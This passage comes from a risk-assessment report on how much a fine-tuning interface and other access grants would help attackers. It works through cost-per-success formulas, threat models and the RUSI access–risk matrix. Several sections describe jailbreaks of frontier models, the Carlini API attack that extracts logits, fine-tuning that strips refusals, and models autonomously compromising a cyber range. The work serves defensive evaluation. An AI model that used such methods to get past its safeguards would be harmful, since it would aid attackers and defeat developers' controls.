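In the same trial, Mythos Preview working without a person averaged 4.0 failures over five runs, about the same as the people it assisted. Zhang and colleagues found that models alone often outperformed novices who used them. Automated tests may therefore be a fair substitute for a trial with people when the task ends in a written answer, but they are a much poorer substitute when someone has to carry out the procedure.

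For the later Mythos 5.1, Anthropic paired five biologists with experts in using language models and asked them to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell the work of plant-disease specialists from that of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Since every team had the model, the exercise can't measure uplift, and participants' opinions are a weak replacement for a control group. In Hong and colleagues' trial, people without AI became more confident over time that it would have helped them, while those with AI became less confident that it was helpful.

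### A trial of one affordance

Most of these trials compare participants who use a model with participants who use internet search, so they measure the uplift from the whole model. A trial of the fine-tuning interface needs the same three arms as the automated tests: default access, the best open alternative and the interface. The open model would be the right baseline only if participants also did better with it than with default access.

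The organisers must also decide who does the fine-tuning. If participants upload their own examples, the trial measures their skill at choosing data as well as the value of the resulting model. If they receive an already fine-tuned model, the trial overstates the uplift for attackers who could not have fine-tuned it themselves. Supplying a ready-made open model is more realistic, as long as someone has already published one.

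The closed model must stay the same throughout the trial. Hong and colleagues gave participants new models as companies released them, which mimics real use. In a trial of the interface, upgrading the closed model would widen its lead over the open one, and the organisers might attribute the difference to fine-tuning. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends fixing the model version for this reason.

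Participants in a trial comparing AI with the internet can open a chatbot at home. In this trial, only the developer can give participants the fine-tuning interface, which makes it easier to keep the arms separate. Participants could still use other companies' models after hours, which might raise success in all three arms and hide part of the difference.

Detecting the 12-point gap between success rates of 30% and 42% would take about 247 people per arm, or 741 in all, at the same power and significance level as before. A small effect on a rare success would be far harder to detect. If a model doubles success from 6.6% to 13.2%, and one permission accounts for the last quarter of that rise, detecting that permission's effect would take more than 6,200 people per arm. A trial of a single affordance is therefore practical only when the expected effect is large.

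### Cheaper substitutes

Asking experts costs much less than running a trial. Before Hong and colleagues released their results, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict them (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The respondents were 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

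| Median forecast or result | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the forecasting error for the AI group, because the 95% confidence interval around its 5.2% success rate is only about 2% to 13%. The virologists' forecasts were furthest off, but the groups of forecasters were too small to establish that superforecasters are better at predicting such results. After seeing the results, respondents predicted that 7% of an AI group would succeed in a repeat with 2026 models. That forecast may be more accurate, but it depends heavily on the trial it would replace.

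Trials on sub-steps give more information per participant because more people succeed. At the rates seen in cell culture, 55.3% and 68.8%, about 199 people per arm would give 80% power. But progress on one step may not carry through to the end, and in the core sequence it did not. Later steps are also hard to compare fairly if participants must qualify for them. Hong and colleagues let people attempt virus production only after they succeeded at cell culture, so the two groups at that stage were no longer random samples. Organisers could start everyone on each step with prepared materials, but would then miss mistakes that carry over from earlier steps.

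METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check the automated tests that developers run on every model. Researchers could compare each model's automated score with the uplift it gave people, then use that relationship to interpret the scores of later models. Two years of trials would produce only four comparisons, each possibly as uncertain as the one from Hong and colleagues. New models would often score above the range tested, and users would become more skilled.

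A relationship based on whole models might not hold for a single permission either. Fine-tuning could raise an automated score sharply by removing refusals, yet help people little if they had already learned to phrase their questions to avoid them. Anthropic says it may skip uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its risk assessment. That is reasonable for a weaker model under the usual access rules, but a new affordance could make the same model more useful to an attacker without improving the model itself.

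METR limits its proposal to decisions that a developer can reverse, since the next trial may be months away. The fine-tuning interface largely meets that condition. If a later trial found more uplift than the automated tests had suggested, the developer could close the interface, although it could not undo an attack that had already happened.

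## Attacker cost and skill

Two tools can give an attacker the same chance of success at different costs. In December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra both took over the network in every run they completed, so their success rates look identical. But the median cost per run fell from $429 with the older model to $168 with the newer one, and the median time fell from 42.6 hours to 15.4.

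Here the model changed and the safeguards were off in both cases, but an affordance can have the same kind of effect. It may cut the money, time or expertise needed to reach the ceiling (the best result an attacker can achieve) without raising it. A test that records only success rates would then show no uplift, even though each attacker could make more attempts and more people could attack. The success rates here may also differ more than they appear. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports 12 successes in 12 attempts for the newer model, which is statistically compatible with a true rate as low as 74%.

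### Cost per success

An attacker's average cost per success has two parts:

cost per success = E / n + c / p

The attacker pays an entry cost E once, before the first attempt, for instance to obtain an account. Spread over n successes, this comes to E/n per success. Each attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, so a success takes 1/p attempts on average, which cost c/p.

*Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses c/p to compare language models on ordinary tasks. It multiplies the average number of tokens per attempt by the price per token, adds charges such as fees for outside services, and divides by the success rate. If a model never succeeds, its cost is infinite. The method also estimates the cost of hiring a human expert, which gives a finite figure for tasks that no model can do. Attackers can sometimes hire an expert too, so the same comparison makes sense for them.

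In the running example, suppose each attempt costs $2,000 with either tool (another invented figure). At a 30% success rate, a success with the open model costs about $6,667 on average. At 42%, a success with the fine-tuning interface costs about $4,762, which is 29% less. An attacker with $100,000 to spend on attempts could expect 15 successes with the open model and 21 with the interface.

A low success rate offers little protection if attempts are cheap. The 367 attempts that Wallace and colleagues extrapolated for gpt-oss would cost $734,000 at $2,000 each, but only $1,835 at $5 each.

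The formula assumes that any target will do. A criminal who will extort any company can move on after a failure, so c/p is a fair estimate. Someone who wants to get into one particular network may fail every time, whatever they spend. For that attacker, the chance of success within a given budget is a better measure.

A saving also matters more to some attackers than to others. If a success earned the attacker $5,500, the attack would be profitable only with the interface. If it earned $100,000, the attack would be profitable either way, and the lower cost would mainly let an attacker with limited money try more often.

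### When access has to be bought

These costs exclude the cost of getting access to the interface. The developer offers it only to 50 vetted research groups, so an outsider might have to invent a research group and get it through the vetting. Suppose that costs $50,000, while the open model has no entry cost. The table shows the total cost of reaching a given number of successes.

| Successes | Open model | Interface, access by fraud | Interface, access already held |
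|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6,667 | $54,762 | $4,762 |
| 10 | $66,667 | $97,619 | $47,619 |
| 26 | $173,333 | $173,810 | $123,810 |
| 27 | $180,000 | $178,571 | $128,571 |
| 50 | $333,333 | $288,095 | $238,095 |

Dividing the $50,000 entry cost by the $1,905 saving per success gives a break-even point of 26.25, so the interface saves the fraudster money only from the 27th success. With a total budget of $100,000, the fraudster could expect about 10 successes with the interface, compared with 15 with the open model. A well-informed outsider who plans only a few attacks would not use the interface, so its marginal uplift for them is zero.

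The result is the opposite for a dishonest member of one of the 50 groups, who already has access, so the interface is cheaper from the first success. The same is true of someone who buys a stolen login for less than $1,905. Vetting raises the cost only for people who still have to get access.

The fraudster also has to keep the account long enough to recover the $50,000 entry cost, which takes 27 successes, or about 64 attempts at a 42% success rate. Each attempt through the interface saves the attacker $800 on average, because 42% of attempts succeed and each success costs $1,905 less than with the open model. If the developer has a fixed chance of detecting misuse and closing the account after each attempt, the fraud loses money on average once that chance exceeds 1.6% ($800 / $50,000). So even weak monitoring can deter this attacker when entry is expensive. It does much less against an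 insider with no entry cost to recover, though an insider may be deterred by the risk to their career.

### What single interface features were worth

The clearest real example of costing individual features is an attack that stole model details. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of several OpenAI models through the ordinary API. This layer produces the logit, or raw score, for each token. The attack relied on log-probabilities and logit bias, a setting that let customers make chosen tokens more or less likely.

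Extracting the whole layer cost $4 for ada and $12 for babbage, both small models. Carlini and colleagues measured only the width of two versions of the larger GPT-3.5 Turbo, for about $200 and $800, and estimated that extracting the whole layer would cost about $2,000 and $8,000. These costs differ by model, and all the figures are for the same interface features.

Carlini and colleagues tested how much the features helped an attacker by comparing how many queries it took to recover each logit when the API returned less information. The table gives the most efficient method in each case.

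| Log-probabilities returned | Queries per logit | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| For the five most likely tokens | 0.25 | 23.0 bits |
| For the most likely token only | 1.0 | 6.1 bits |
| None | 3.7 | 18.0 bits |

Removing log-probabilities raised the number of queries about 15-fold, but the attack still worked as long as customers could use logit bias. The cost in the middle row is lower than in the last row, but the results are much less precise, and matching the last row's precision could take many more queries. Costs per success are comparable only if "success" means the same thing in each case.

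Carlini and colleagues found that the attack was ten times cheaper when the attacker could use both features. They therefore suggested that providers could offer both features but forbid using them in the same query. OpenAI had already done this in 2023 with another pair of options. A developer that assessed log-probabilities alone would have missed most of the saving. Developers can similarly underestimate the first of two affordances that reinforce each other.

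After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs to block it or make it more expensive. The paper doesn't specify the changes, but says they were similar to its suggestions. Besides the ban on combining features, these suggestions included removing logit bias, adding noise to the outputs and limiting the number of queries that use logit bias.

The paper also counts money and time separately. Some methods are faster but more expensive. Customers pay by the token, but a limit on requests per minute determines how long an attack takes, so raising a grantee's rate limit could shorten an attack without changing its price.

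The dollar figures cover API fees but not the work of inventing the attack. That work took the first team a lot of effort, but anyone who later read the paper could skip nearly all of it. A low cost per success also doesn't imply much harm. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this one layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to other layers. They also left open whether the attack threatened developers more than distillation, which ordinary access already allows.

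### Costing a whole attack

An affordance usually reduces the money, time or expertise needed for only some stages of an attack, and the total saving depends on how much those stages required to begin with. In the Google DeepMind paper *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025) argue that advanced models create cyber risk mainly by sharply reducing these requirements for stages where they used to be high. They propose tracking the requirements the way economists track inflation, with a "basket" of typical attacks instead of consumer goods.

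Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten of Google's offensive security experts to estimate the working days and direct expenses that a median Google security specialist would need to repeat 13 major attacks without AI. The attacks included Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. To find the expensive stages, the researchers converted the days to dollars at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it took at least 10% of the total resources.

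Weaponization, which means preparing the malware or other means of attack, was a bottleneck in nine cases and accounted for about 36% of the resources on average, or $206,700. Reconnaissance was a bottleneck in seven cases and averaged 19%, or $44,800. At those shares, an affordance that halved the cost of weaponization would reduce the total by about 18%, and one that eliminated it would still leave nearly two-thirds of the total. Halving the cost of reconnaissance would reduce the total by about 10%.

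The dollar amounts are rough. Only one expert made the initial estimate for six of the 13 attacks, though a second then commented on it. SolarWinds alone raised the average for the last stage, in which the attacker steals or destroys something, from $16,500 to $525,000. A Google salary may also be a poor guide to what a criminal gang pays. Each stage's share of the cost is probably more reliable than the dollar amounts, because an error in the salary changes every stage's labour costs by the same proportion.

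The framework is meant to produce a "cost differential score" for each model, but the paper gives none. It instead shows the possible savings in a heatmap based on tests of Gemini 2.0 Flash, which solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges and is now long out of date. The proposed measures would still suit a test of one affordance. These are the time taken compared with a baseline, the success rate, the expertise required, and how easily the model can repeat a task on many targets. The tester would need to use the best open alternative as the baseline, instead of people without AI tools.

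### Hours needed to defeat safeguards

Evaluators often measure the expertise an attack requires in hours of specialist work. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, describes specialists searching for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across many harmful requests, to make two leading systems released six months apart answer forbidden questions about biology. Finding one took 10 minutes for one system and more than 7 hours for the other, about 40 times as long. Both jailbreaks extracted answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, so the stronger safeguards increased the effort required but barely reduced the accuracy an attacker could reach.

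Safeguards against cyber misuse have taken a similar time to break. According to The Decoder, AISI's testers took six hours in 2026 to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version.

Other testers measure the same barrier in dollars. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that of four leading models, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each failed for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the testing. A model that withstands testing on one budget may still fail on a larger one.

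The hours come from one team's search, and another team might have been faster or slower. They also measure experts' time, and AISI expects a novice to take far longer to develop an attack like the 7-hour one. Since a universal jailbreak can be reused, the hours should be counted once, as part of getting started, and not again for each attempt. AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains how a developer could test each safeguard separately and combine the results into the estimate of delay needed for the pathogen safety case.

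The relevant measure of an affordance is how many hours it saves an attacker. Switching the filters off saves all the time an attacker would have spent getting around them. AISI warns that access to a fine-tuning API can also create weaknesses that are hard to fix. If the API let an expert remove refusals in one hour instead of seven, it would save six hours, but it might save none compared with using an open model whose refusals someone has already removed.

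### A skill ladder

AISI grades its cyber tasks by the experience a person would need, from less than a year for an apprentice to more than ten years for an expert. The ladder below adds a novice, a practitioner with a few years' experience and a state team. All its success rates are invented. The running example has so far assumed that the attacker is the practitioner. The savings assume $2,000 per attempt and no entry cost.

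| Attacker | Best existing route | With the interface | Uplift | Saving per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 10% | 10% | 0 points | $0 |
| Apprentice | 20% | 24% | 4 points | $1,667 |
| Practitioner | 30% | 42% | 12 points | $1,905 |
| Expert | 50% | 58% | 8 points | $552 |
| State team | 80% | 82% | 2 points | $61 |

The uplift is greatest for attackers of intermediate skill. The novice gains nothing because they don't know which training examples to choose, while the state team can already build most of what it needs. The apprentice's success rate rises by only a third as many points as the practitioner's, but the apprentice saves nearly as much per success because each success takes more attempts when the success rate is low.

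Real fine-tuning may well follow this pattern. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology datasets probably took more expertise than a novice has. Computing power is a smaller obstacle, since Wei and colleagues worked with a budget of $36. A hosted interface also handles some of the technical work, but the user still has to choose the examples, judge whether the new copy is better and carry out the attack. An apprentice might therefore get more from the interface than from trying to fine-tune an open model alone, which is why the table lists some uplift for the apprentice.

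Other affordances help people with different levels of skill. Anyone who can use a chatbot can use a model with its filters off. Removing the filters may save novices the most time, because they would have taken the longest to get around them. By contrast, few people know how to exploit log-probabilities.

More autonomous models could also make an attacker's skill less important. On Zero Energy, AISI gave the models only an objective, and they planned the attack and built their own tools. If attacks on real companies worked the same way, a novice with an unfiltered model might do almost as well as an expert. The evidence doesn't show this, because no security staff were responding to the attack, a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended, and AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

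### One expert, many novices

The ladder assumes that everyone works alone, but an expert could do the difficult part once and pass the result to people who couldn't have done it. This has already happened with open models, many of which have public "uncensored" versions, as Wallace and colleagues note. AISI's two jailbreaks suggest that sharing matters for closed models too. The one that took 10 minutes used a publicly known weakness, while the one that took 7 hours required a new method, though the safeguards had also improved between the two.

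Some rating schemes now rate how easy a method is to find separately from how easy it is to use. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scheme for jailbreaks, described in Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, scores ease of discovery and ease of deployment from 0 to 3 each. A jailbreak that takes an expert weeks to find but that anyone can paste into a chat window would score low on discovery and high on deployment. The scheme also scores the capability gained beyond existing tools, which it treats as the most important dimension. The Forum is still collecting comments and advises against relying on the scheme yet.

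Novices who gain nothing from using the fine-tuning interface themselves could still gain substantially if an expert packages a fine-tuned model for them. Suppose an expert gets access by fraud, trains a copy for network intrusion and sells the use of it to 100 novices, who then succeed 28% of the time instead of 10%. The apparent gain is 18 percentage points. But the expert could also have packaged an open model, and if novices succeeded 20% of the time with that, the interface would add only 8 points. Leaving the packaged open model out of the baseline would more than double the estimated uplift.

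Sharing also makes the $50,000 entry cost easier to recover. At these rates, recovering it takes about 63 attempts, which is a lot for one attacker but less than one attempt for each of the 100 buyers.

But a copy on the developer's servers is harder to share than a downloaded model. Every buyer's requests have to go through the expert's account, where heavy or varied use may attract attention, and closing that account cuts off all the buyers at once. The expert could avoid this by selling finished malware or by distilling the copy into an open model. Request limits and checks on who is using each account would make the packaged service less attractive, but they would do little about a product the expert needs to make only once.

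Packaging works best when the product can carry out most of the task itself, as malware can. For the network intrusion, a developer should therefore assume that some novices will get an expert's version of the attack, and estimate their uplift on that basis. Someone who buys a fine-tuned model that writes better laboratory instructions still has to carry them out, and in the trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed the core laboratory tasks even with the leading models of 2025.

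## Threat actors and the ways access reaches them

The 12-point uplift of the fine-tuning interface applies to one attempt by one attacker who already has the interface. To turn it into expected harm, the developer must also estimate how many attackers would get the interface, how often each would try, and how much damage a successful attempt would do. Some of these numbers come from crime records, but most come from expert judgement, since tests of the model can't supply them.

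### Types of attacker and how often they try

Hurel and colleagues list state-sponsored groups, criminals, commercial competitors and insiders among those who might deliberately exploit access to a frontier model. These actors' motives determine which harms to count. A competitor who steals a research group's login probably wants to copy the model, not break into a company's network.

Murray and colleagues classify cyberattackers by the operations they can carry out, using a five-level scale of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) from a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND. OC1 covers amateur attempts by hobbyists, and OC5 covers the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The nine scenarios in their cyber model cover all five levels.

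| Level | Attacks modelled | Targets |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Phishing and email fraud | Organisations with money or valuable data |
| OC2 | Data theft with bought logins; stealing logins for sale | The same |
| OC3 | Flooding websites with traffic; ransomware against small and large companies | The same |
| OC4 | Sabotage of small and large facilities | Critical infrastructure |
| OC5 | Espionage | Government, defence and communications |

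Murray and colleagues favoured attacks that were already common and kept only those where they expected AI to help. They dropped combinations they considered unrealistic, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. This made the work manageable, but it left out people who can't mount an attack today, though they might with better tools. Such cases are hard to model because there may be no baseline to scale up. If no amateurs now attack uranium plants, the baseline number of attackers is zero, and an analyst has to guess the new number.

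Murray and colleagues found no clear overall link between an attacker's level and how much the AI of late 2025 raised expected harm, though amateur phishing showed the largest proportional rise.

Even the number of attempts is uncertain for common crimes. Attackers rarely publicise their failures and victims often keep quiet about breaches, so failed attacks leave few public records. For a ten-person gang that uses ransomware against small and medium-sized companies, Murray and colleagues calculated the number of attempts per year in three ways:

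- 150, from the amount of work such a gang could do;
- 350, from past successes per gang member, assuming that 10% of attempts succeed;
- 400, assuming that the gang needs one ransom a month to stay motivated, that 10% of attempts succeed technically, and that 30% of those victims pay.

They settled on 200 attempts a year, with a range of 75 to 500. They published their reasoning, so anyone can check it, and 200 fits poorly with their other assumptions. At the same success and payment rates, 200 attempts would bring in six ransoms a year, half of what they assume the gang needs. Using 400 instead would double the expected harm from each gang.

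### A model based on attackers' time

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* uses seven inputs to model a different type of attacker, a novice with little or no relevant experience and a budget of less than $30,000. An attempt counts only if the novice spends more than two weeks on it.

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Threat experts |
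| D | Expected damage from a success | Threat experts |
| f(t) | Distribution of the time t that attackers will spend | Threat experts |
| p_none(t) | Chance of success after time t with no AI assistant | Threat experts |
| p_pre(t) | The same with an assistant that has no safeguards | Threat experts, using capability tests |
| Q | Dangerous requests that a novice makes per day | Threat experts, using capability tests |
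| E(r) | Time needed to get r requests past the safeguards | A red team |

Risk is a product, like the earlier formula for expected harm, but it averages the chance of success over attackers who give up at different times:

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

With p_none, the formula gives the risk without the assistant. To find the risk from an assistant with safeguards, the model shifts the curve for the unprotected assistant:

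p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

An attacker who makes r requests at a rate of Q per day needs r/Q days. Safeguards add E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success that much later.

In an invented case, getting around a model's safeguards takes one extra day for each day of useful work. An attacker who spends 60 days with the safeguarded model then gets as far as one who spends 30 days with an unprotected model.

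| Time attacker will spend | Share of attackers | No assistant | No safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 70% | 0.5% | 2% | 1% |
| 60 days | 20% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| 120 days | 10% | 3% | 10% | 6% |
| Average | | 0.85% | 3.6% | 1.7% |

With 10 attempts a year and $100 million of damage per success, expected annual harm is $8.5 million without the assistant, $36 million with the assistant but no safeguards, and $17 million with the assistant and safeguards. The assistant's uplift is therefore $27.5 million a year without safeguards and $8.5 million with them.

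The formula can underestimate an attacker's chance of success when safeguards are very strong. If each useful day required nine more days of evasion, an attacker with 30 days would get only three days of help, and the formula might give a chance of success below the 0.5% they had without the assistant. A sensible attacker would stop using the assistant, so an analyst should take the higher of the two chances.

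Only E(r) comes directly from an experiment. The developer pays a red team to get a set of harmful requests answered, and records how long this takes. The safety case recommends hiring people with no shares in the company, since shareholders would profit from the product's release and might go easy on it. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account after a ban. For the 50 research groups, a ban would delay an attacker much longer than on a public service, because a banned group can't simply open another account.

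To apply this model to the fine-tuning interface, the developer would run it with and without the interface. Weaker refusals would lower E(r), and any new skill would raise p_pre. The developer should also replace p_none with the curve for the best open alternative.

The safety case describes its model as "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters". It also uses the model to estimate how quickly risk would rise if someone published a jailbreak that defeated every safeguard. In one simulation, risk took three months to pass the developer's limit, so a developer that responded within a month would be in time. Risk rose this slowly because the modelled attack takes weeks or months of work. Network intrusions can take less than a day, as in AISI's Zero Energy tests, and the safety case does not solve the problem of fast attacks.

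### A cyber model based on expert judgement

Researchers ask experts for these inputs mainly because other evidence is scarce. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) notes that AI-enabled attacks have few historical precedents, so early risk models must rely heavily on expert judgement. It cites the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also uses expert judgement to estimate the risks of nuclear power plants. The paper predicts that uplift studies will later replace some of this judgement in AI risk models.

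Murray and colleagues invited 43 cybersecurity experts to estimate how AI would change the small-company ransomware scenario, and nine agreed. The experts estimated the value of each factor, such as the number of gangs or the chance of getting into a network, if attackers had an AI system that could solve a particular benchmark task and all easier ones. With ten factors and five tasks per factor, each expert was asked for 50 estimates. Each estimate consisted of a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and the expert's confidence that the truth lay between those two values. The experts discussed their answers online and then revised them.

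To combine the answers, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplies the values. Repeating this many times produces a distribution of expected harm. Using one expert at a time preserves links between answers, since someone who expects more attackers may also expect them to succeed more often.

In the companion paper on their method, Murray and colleagues explain that each interval reflects only the expert's uncertainty within the bounds of the model. If the model leaves out something important, the true value may lie well outside the resulting range.

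The benchmarks are a weakness in the estimates. Cybench consists of 40 hacking puzzles and BountyBench of 40 real software flaws. Neither tests the ability to deceive people, but several scenarios involve phishing, so the estimates for those steps infer persuasive ability from technical skill. Some of the experts' answers also look like mistakes. One expert apparently overlooked the baseline and gave a value for attackers with AI that was only a third as high. Another gave the same answer for every task, regardless of difficulty.

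The model leaves out how defenders would respond, for instance by using AI themselves. It may also handle rare disasters poorly. Murray and colleagues suspect that a few catastrophic attacks account for much of the expected damage, and experts find it hard to allow for these when estimating an average. The chance that harm exceeds a given amount may therefore be more useful to a decision-maker than the average.

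The model assumes that every attacker can use the AI system's dangerous capabilities in full. For an access decision, its most important omission is the probability that an attacker obtains such access. Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by this probability, but leave it out because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. That is reasonable for a public AI system. But nearly all attackers will never have access to the fine-tuning interface, so in that case the probability largely determines the result.

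### From a vetted group to an attacker

An attacker might get the interface from one of the 50 groups in four main ways. Hurel and colleagues give real examples of similar failures, though not necessarily ones involving outside evaluators.

A **dishonest grantee** is a person inside a group, or a group that lied in its application, that misuses the access it was granted. In 2025, US prosecutors accused a former Google employee of stealing information about the company's AI data centres, so vetting by an employer doesn't guarantee honesty. Security screening helps against this route, as do logs of what each group does, provided someone reads them.

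**Stolen credentials.** An outsider steals a group's password or access token. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to extract large amounts of data. Hurel and colleagues recommend multifactor authentication, hardware security keys and giving each user only the permissions they need.

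**Access left open.** When an account keeps working after its project ends, nobody in the group is likely to notice if a former member or a thief uses it. Automatic expiry is the obvious remedy. Hurel and colleagues' example for this category is a contractor that left a folder about its work for Anthropic open to anyone, though that is a case of accidental exposure. There was no sign that anyone had misused the folder.

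**Accidental exposure.** In February 2023, Meta sent the LLaMA model to approved researchers, and its weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Meta couldn't take them back. With the fine-tuning interface, the weights stay on the developer's servers, so a similar mistake would expose a set of training examples or a login, which the developer could cancel.

The running example assumes a 0.2% chance per group per year that someone who wants to carry out the intrusion gets to use the interface. The table divides this invented figure among the four routes.

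| Route | Chance per group per year |
|---|---|
| Stolen credentials | 0.10% |
| Dishonest grantee | 0.05% |
| Access left open | 0.03% |
| Accidental exposure | 0.02% |
| Total | 0.20% |

If hardware keys halved the risk of stolen credentials, the total risk would fall by a quarter, to 0.15%. If automatic expiry eliminated the risk from old accounts, the total would fall by 15%. A developer with real figures could decide which control to pay for first. Such figures are hard to find because companies disclose few incidents involving frontier models.

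A thief may also have no interest in attacking anyone. In one scenario modelled by Murray and colleagues, a broker steals logins and sells them, and most of the harm comes from what the buyer does. A login to the interface could be sold in the same way, so the developer has to consider the skills and motives of likely buyers as well as those of the thief.

The groups' risks may not be independent either. Suppose all 50 groups sign in through the same outside company, and the only danger is a 0.2% chance per year that someone breaches it and gets every login. The expected number of compromised groups is still 0.1 a year (50 × 0.2%), but all 50 would be compromised together, on average once every 500 years. The Drift theft shows how a single supplier can expose many customers.

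### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

Hurel and colleagues rate how much each type of access contributes to these and other security risks. HIGH means access is a primary mechanism for amplifying the threat and the attack would be significantly harder without it. MED means access meaningfully helps but is not the primary mechanism, and LOW means its contribution is indirect or limited. A dash in the table means the matrix gives no rating.

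| Access type | Model theft | Rebuilding | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Weaponisation | Exposure | Credentials | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries and outputs | MED | LOW | – | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | MED |
| Reading internals | HIGH | MED | – | MED | MED | HIGH | MED | – |
| Changing internals | MED | – | HIGH | HIGH | HIGH | MED | MED | HIGH |
| Configuration | – | – | LOW | MED | – | MED | MED | MED |
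| Training data | – | HIGH | MED | LOW | MED | HIGH | MED | – |
| Evaluation data | – | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | HIGH | MED | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | MED | – | – | – | HIGH |
| Computing infrastructure | MED | LOW | MED | LOW | MED | MED | HIGH | HIGH |

"Rebuilding" means learning enough about a model's development to make a similar one. "Manipulation" means changing how the model behaves, and "weaponisation" means using it to cause real harm. The last three columns cover accidental exposure, stolen credentials and access that continues after its authorisation expires.

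Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals carries the highest risk, and it has the most HIGH ratings in the table, with four. They also name queries and evaluation data as the types with the lowest overall risk. The table supports this less clearly, because queries and evaluation data have one HIGH rating each and configuration has none.

Fine-tuning belongs to the highest-risk row, which also covers direct edits to the weights and safety controls, but not all of that row's ratings fit the interface for the 50 groups. Hurel and colleagues describe manipulation as a lasting change that affects all later users. Each group would fine-tune a copy that only its members use, so the HIGH rating for manipulation largely doesn't apply. The ratings for jailbreaks and weaponisation are more relevant, because an attacker could train away a copy's refusals and use it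 for an intrusion.

The ratings can't show the marginal uplift of that copy, because Hurel and colleagues left open models out of their research. Their example of manipulation is WormGPT, a tool for criminals. Its creator claimed to have fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J 6B, on malware data, which would have required no special access to a closed model.

The matrix also doesn't distinguish between giving access to five people and giving it to five million, and its ratings don't convert into probabilities. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings "merely indicative rather than conclusive" and expect to revise them. They developed the matrix through three workshops in late 2025 and consulted 39 experts, including some from AI companies. Google supported the project and, as a developer of closed models, has an interest in how the industry judges access risks, though according to the report, the views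 in it are not necessarily Google's. The matrix works best as a checklist of what could go wrong with a type of access, before anyone estimates how likely it is.

### Access that employees already have

A developer's own employees can often fine-tune its models, so giving the same access to a smaller number of outsiders may not increase the total risk much. Suppose 1,000 employees have this access and 200 outsiders, in 50 groups of four, receive it too. If everyone were equally likely to misuse the access or lose a login, the total risk would rise by 20%.

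Comparing the risk from outsiders with the risk from employees helps check whether a developer is being consistent. The hypothetical rate of 0.2% per group is about 0.05% per person. At that rate, the 1,000 employees would account for 0.5 compromises a year, compared with 0.1 for the outsiders. A developer that accepts the risk from employees but refuses the smaller risk from outsiders needs a reason for treating them differently.

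A developer may have a reason to restrict outsiders' access to a model more than employees' access. It can require employees to use secure computers, monitor their work and fire them, but it has less control over an outside group's equipment and staff. Suppose 1,000 employees and 200 outsiders have access. If each outsider were five times as likely as an employee to be the source of a compromise, the outsiders would add as much risk as the employees. The benefits differ too, since the developer can't build the model without giving some employees access.

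The comparison with employees also doesn't change the harm the grant adds. An extra 0.1 compromises a year does the same harm whether the baseline is 0.5 or 50. The argument is stronger over the longer term, because companies have more reason to protect models from their own staff as the models become more dangerous. An interface safe to give an untrusted employee would also be safer and cheaper to offer to outsiders.

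### The estimate for the 50 groups

The running example can now combine its inputs, all of them invented:

extra harmful events per year = groups × chance of compromise × attempts × uplift × share that becomes real harm

= 50 × 0.002 × 5 × 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.0006

If each of 50 groups has a 0.2% chance of being compromised in a year, the expected number of compromises is 0.1 a year. The chance of at least one is slightly lower, 1 − 0.998^50 = 9.5%, because more than one group could be compromised in the same year. Each compromise leads to five attempts before the developer closes the account or the attacker gives up. The uplift is 12 percentage points per attempt.

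The final 1% is the share of successes on proxy tasks that would correspond to a harmful event in the real world. It accounts for what the tasks leave out, such as vigilant security staff, unfamiliar networks and the work of turning a break-in into damage. The earlier figure of $240,000 of added harm per attempt was based on counting every success on a proxy task as a real intrusion. Multiplying it by 1% gives $2,400.

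The result is one extra harmful event about every 1,700 years. At $2 million per event, the interface adds about $1,200 of expected harm a year.

Now suppose the developer offers the same interface to the public and 20 hostile people use it. With the other inputs unchanged, the estimate is

20 × 5 × 0.12 × 0.01 = 0.12

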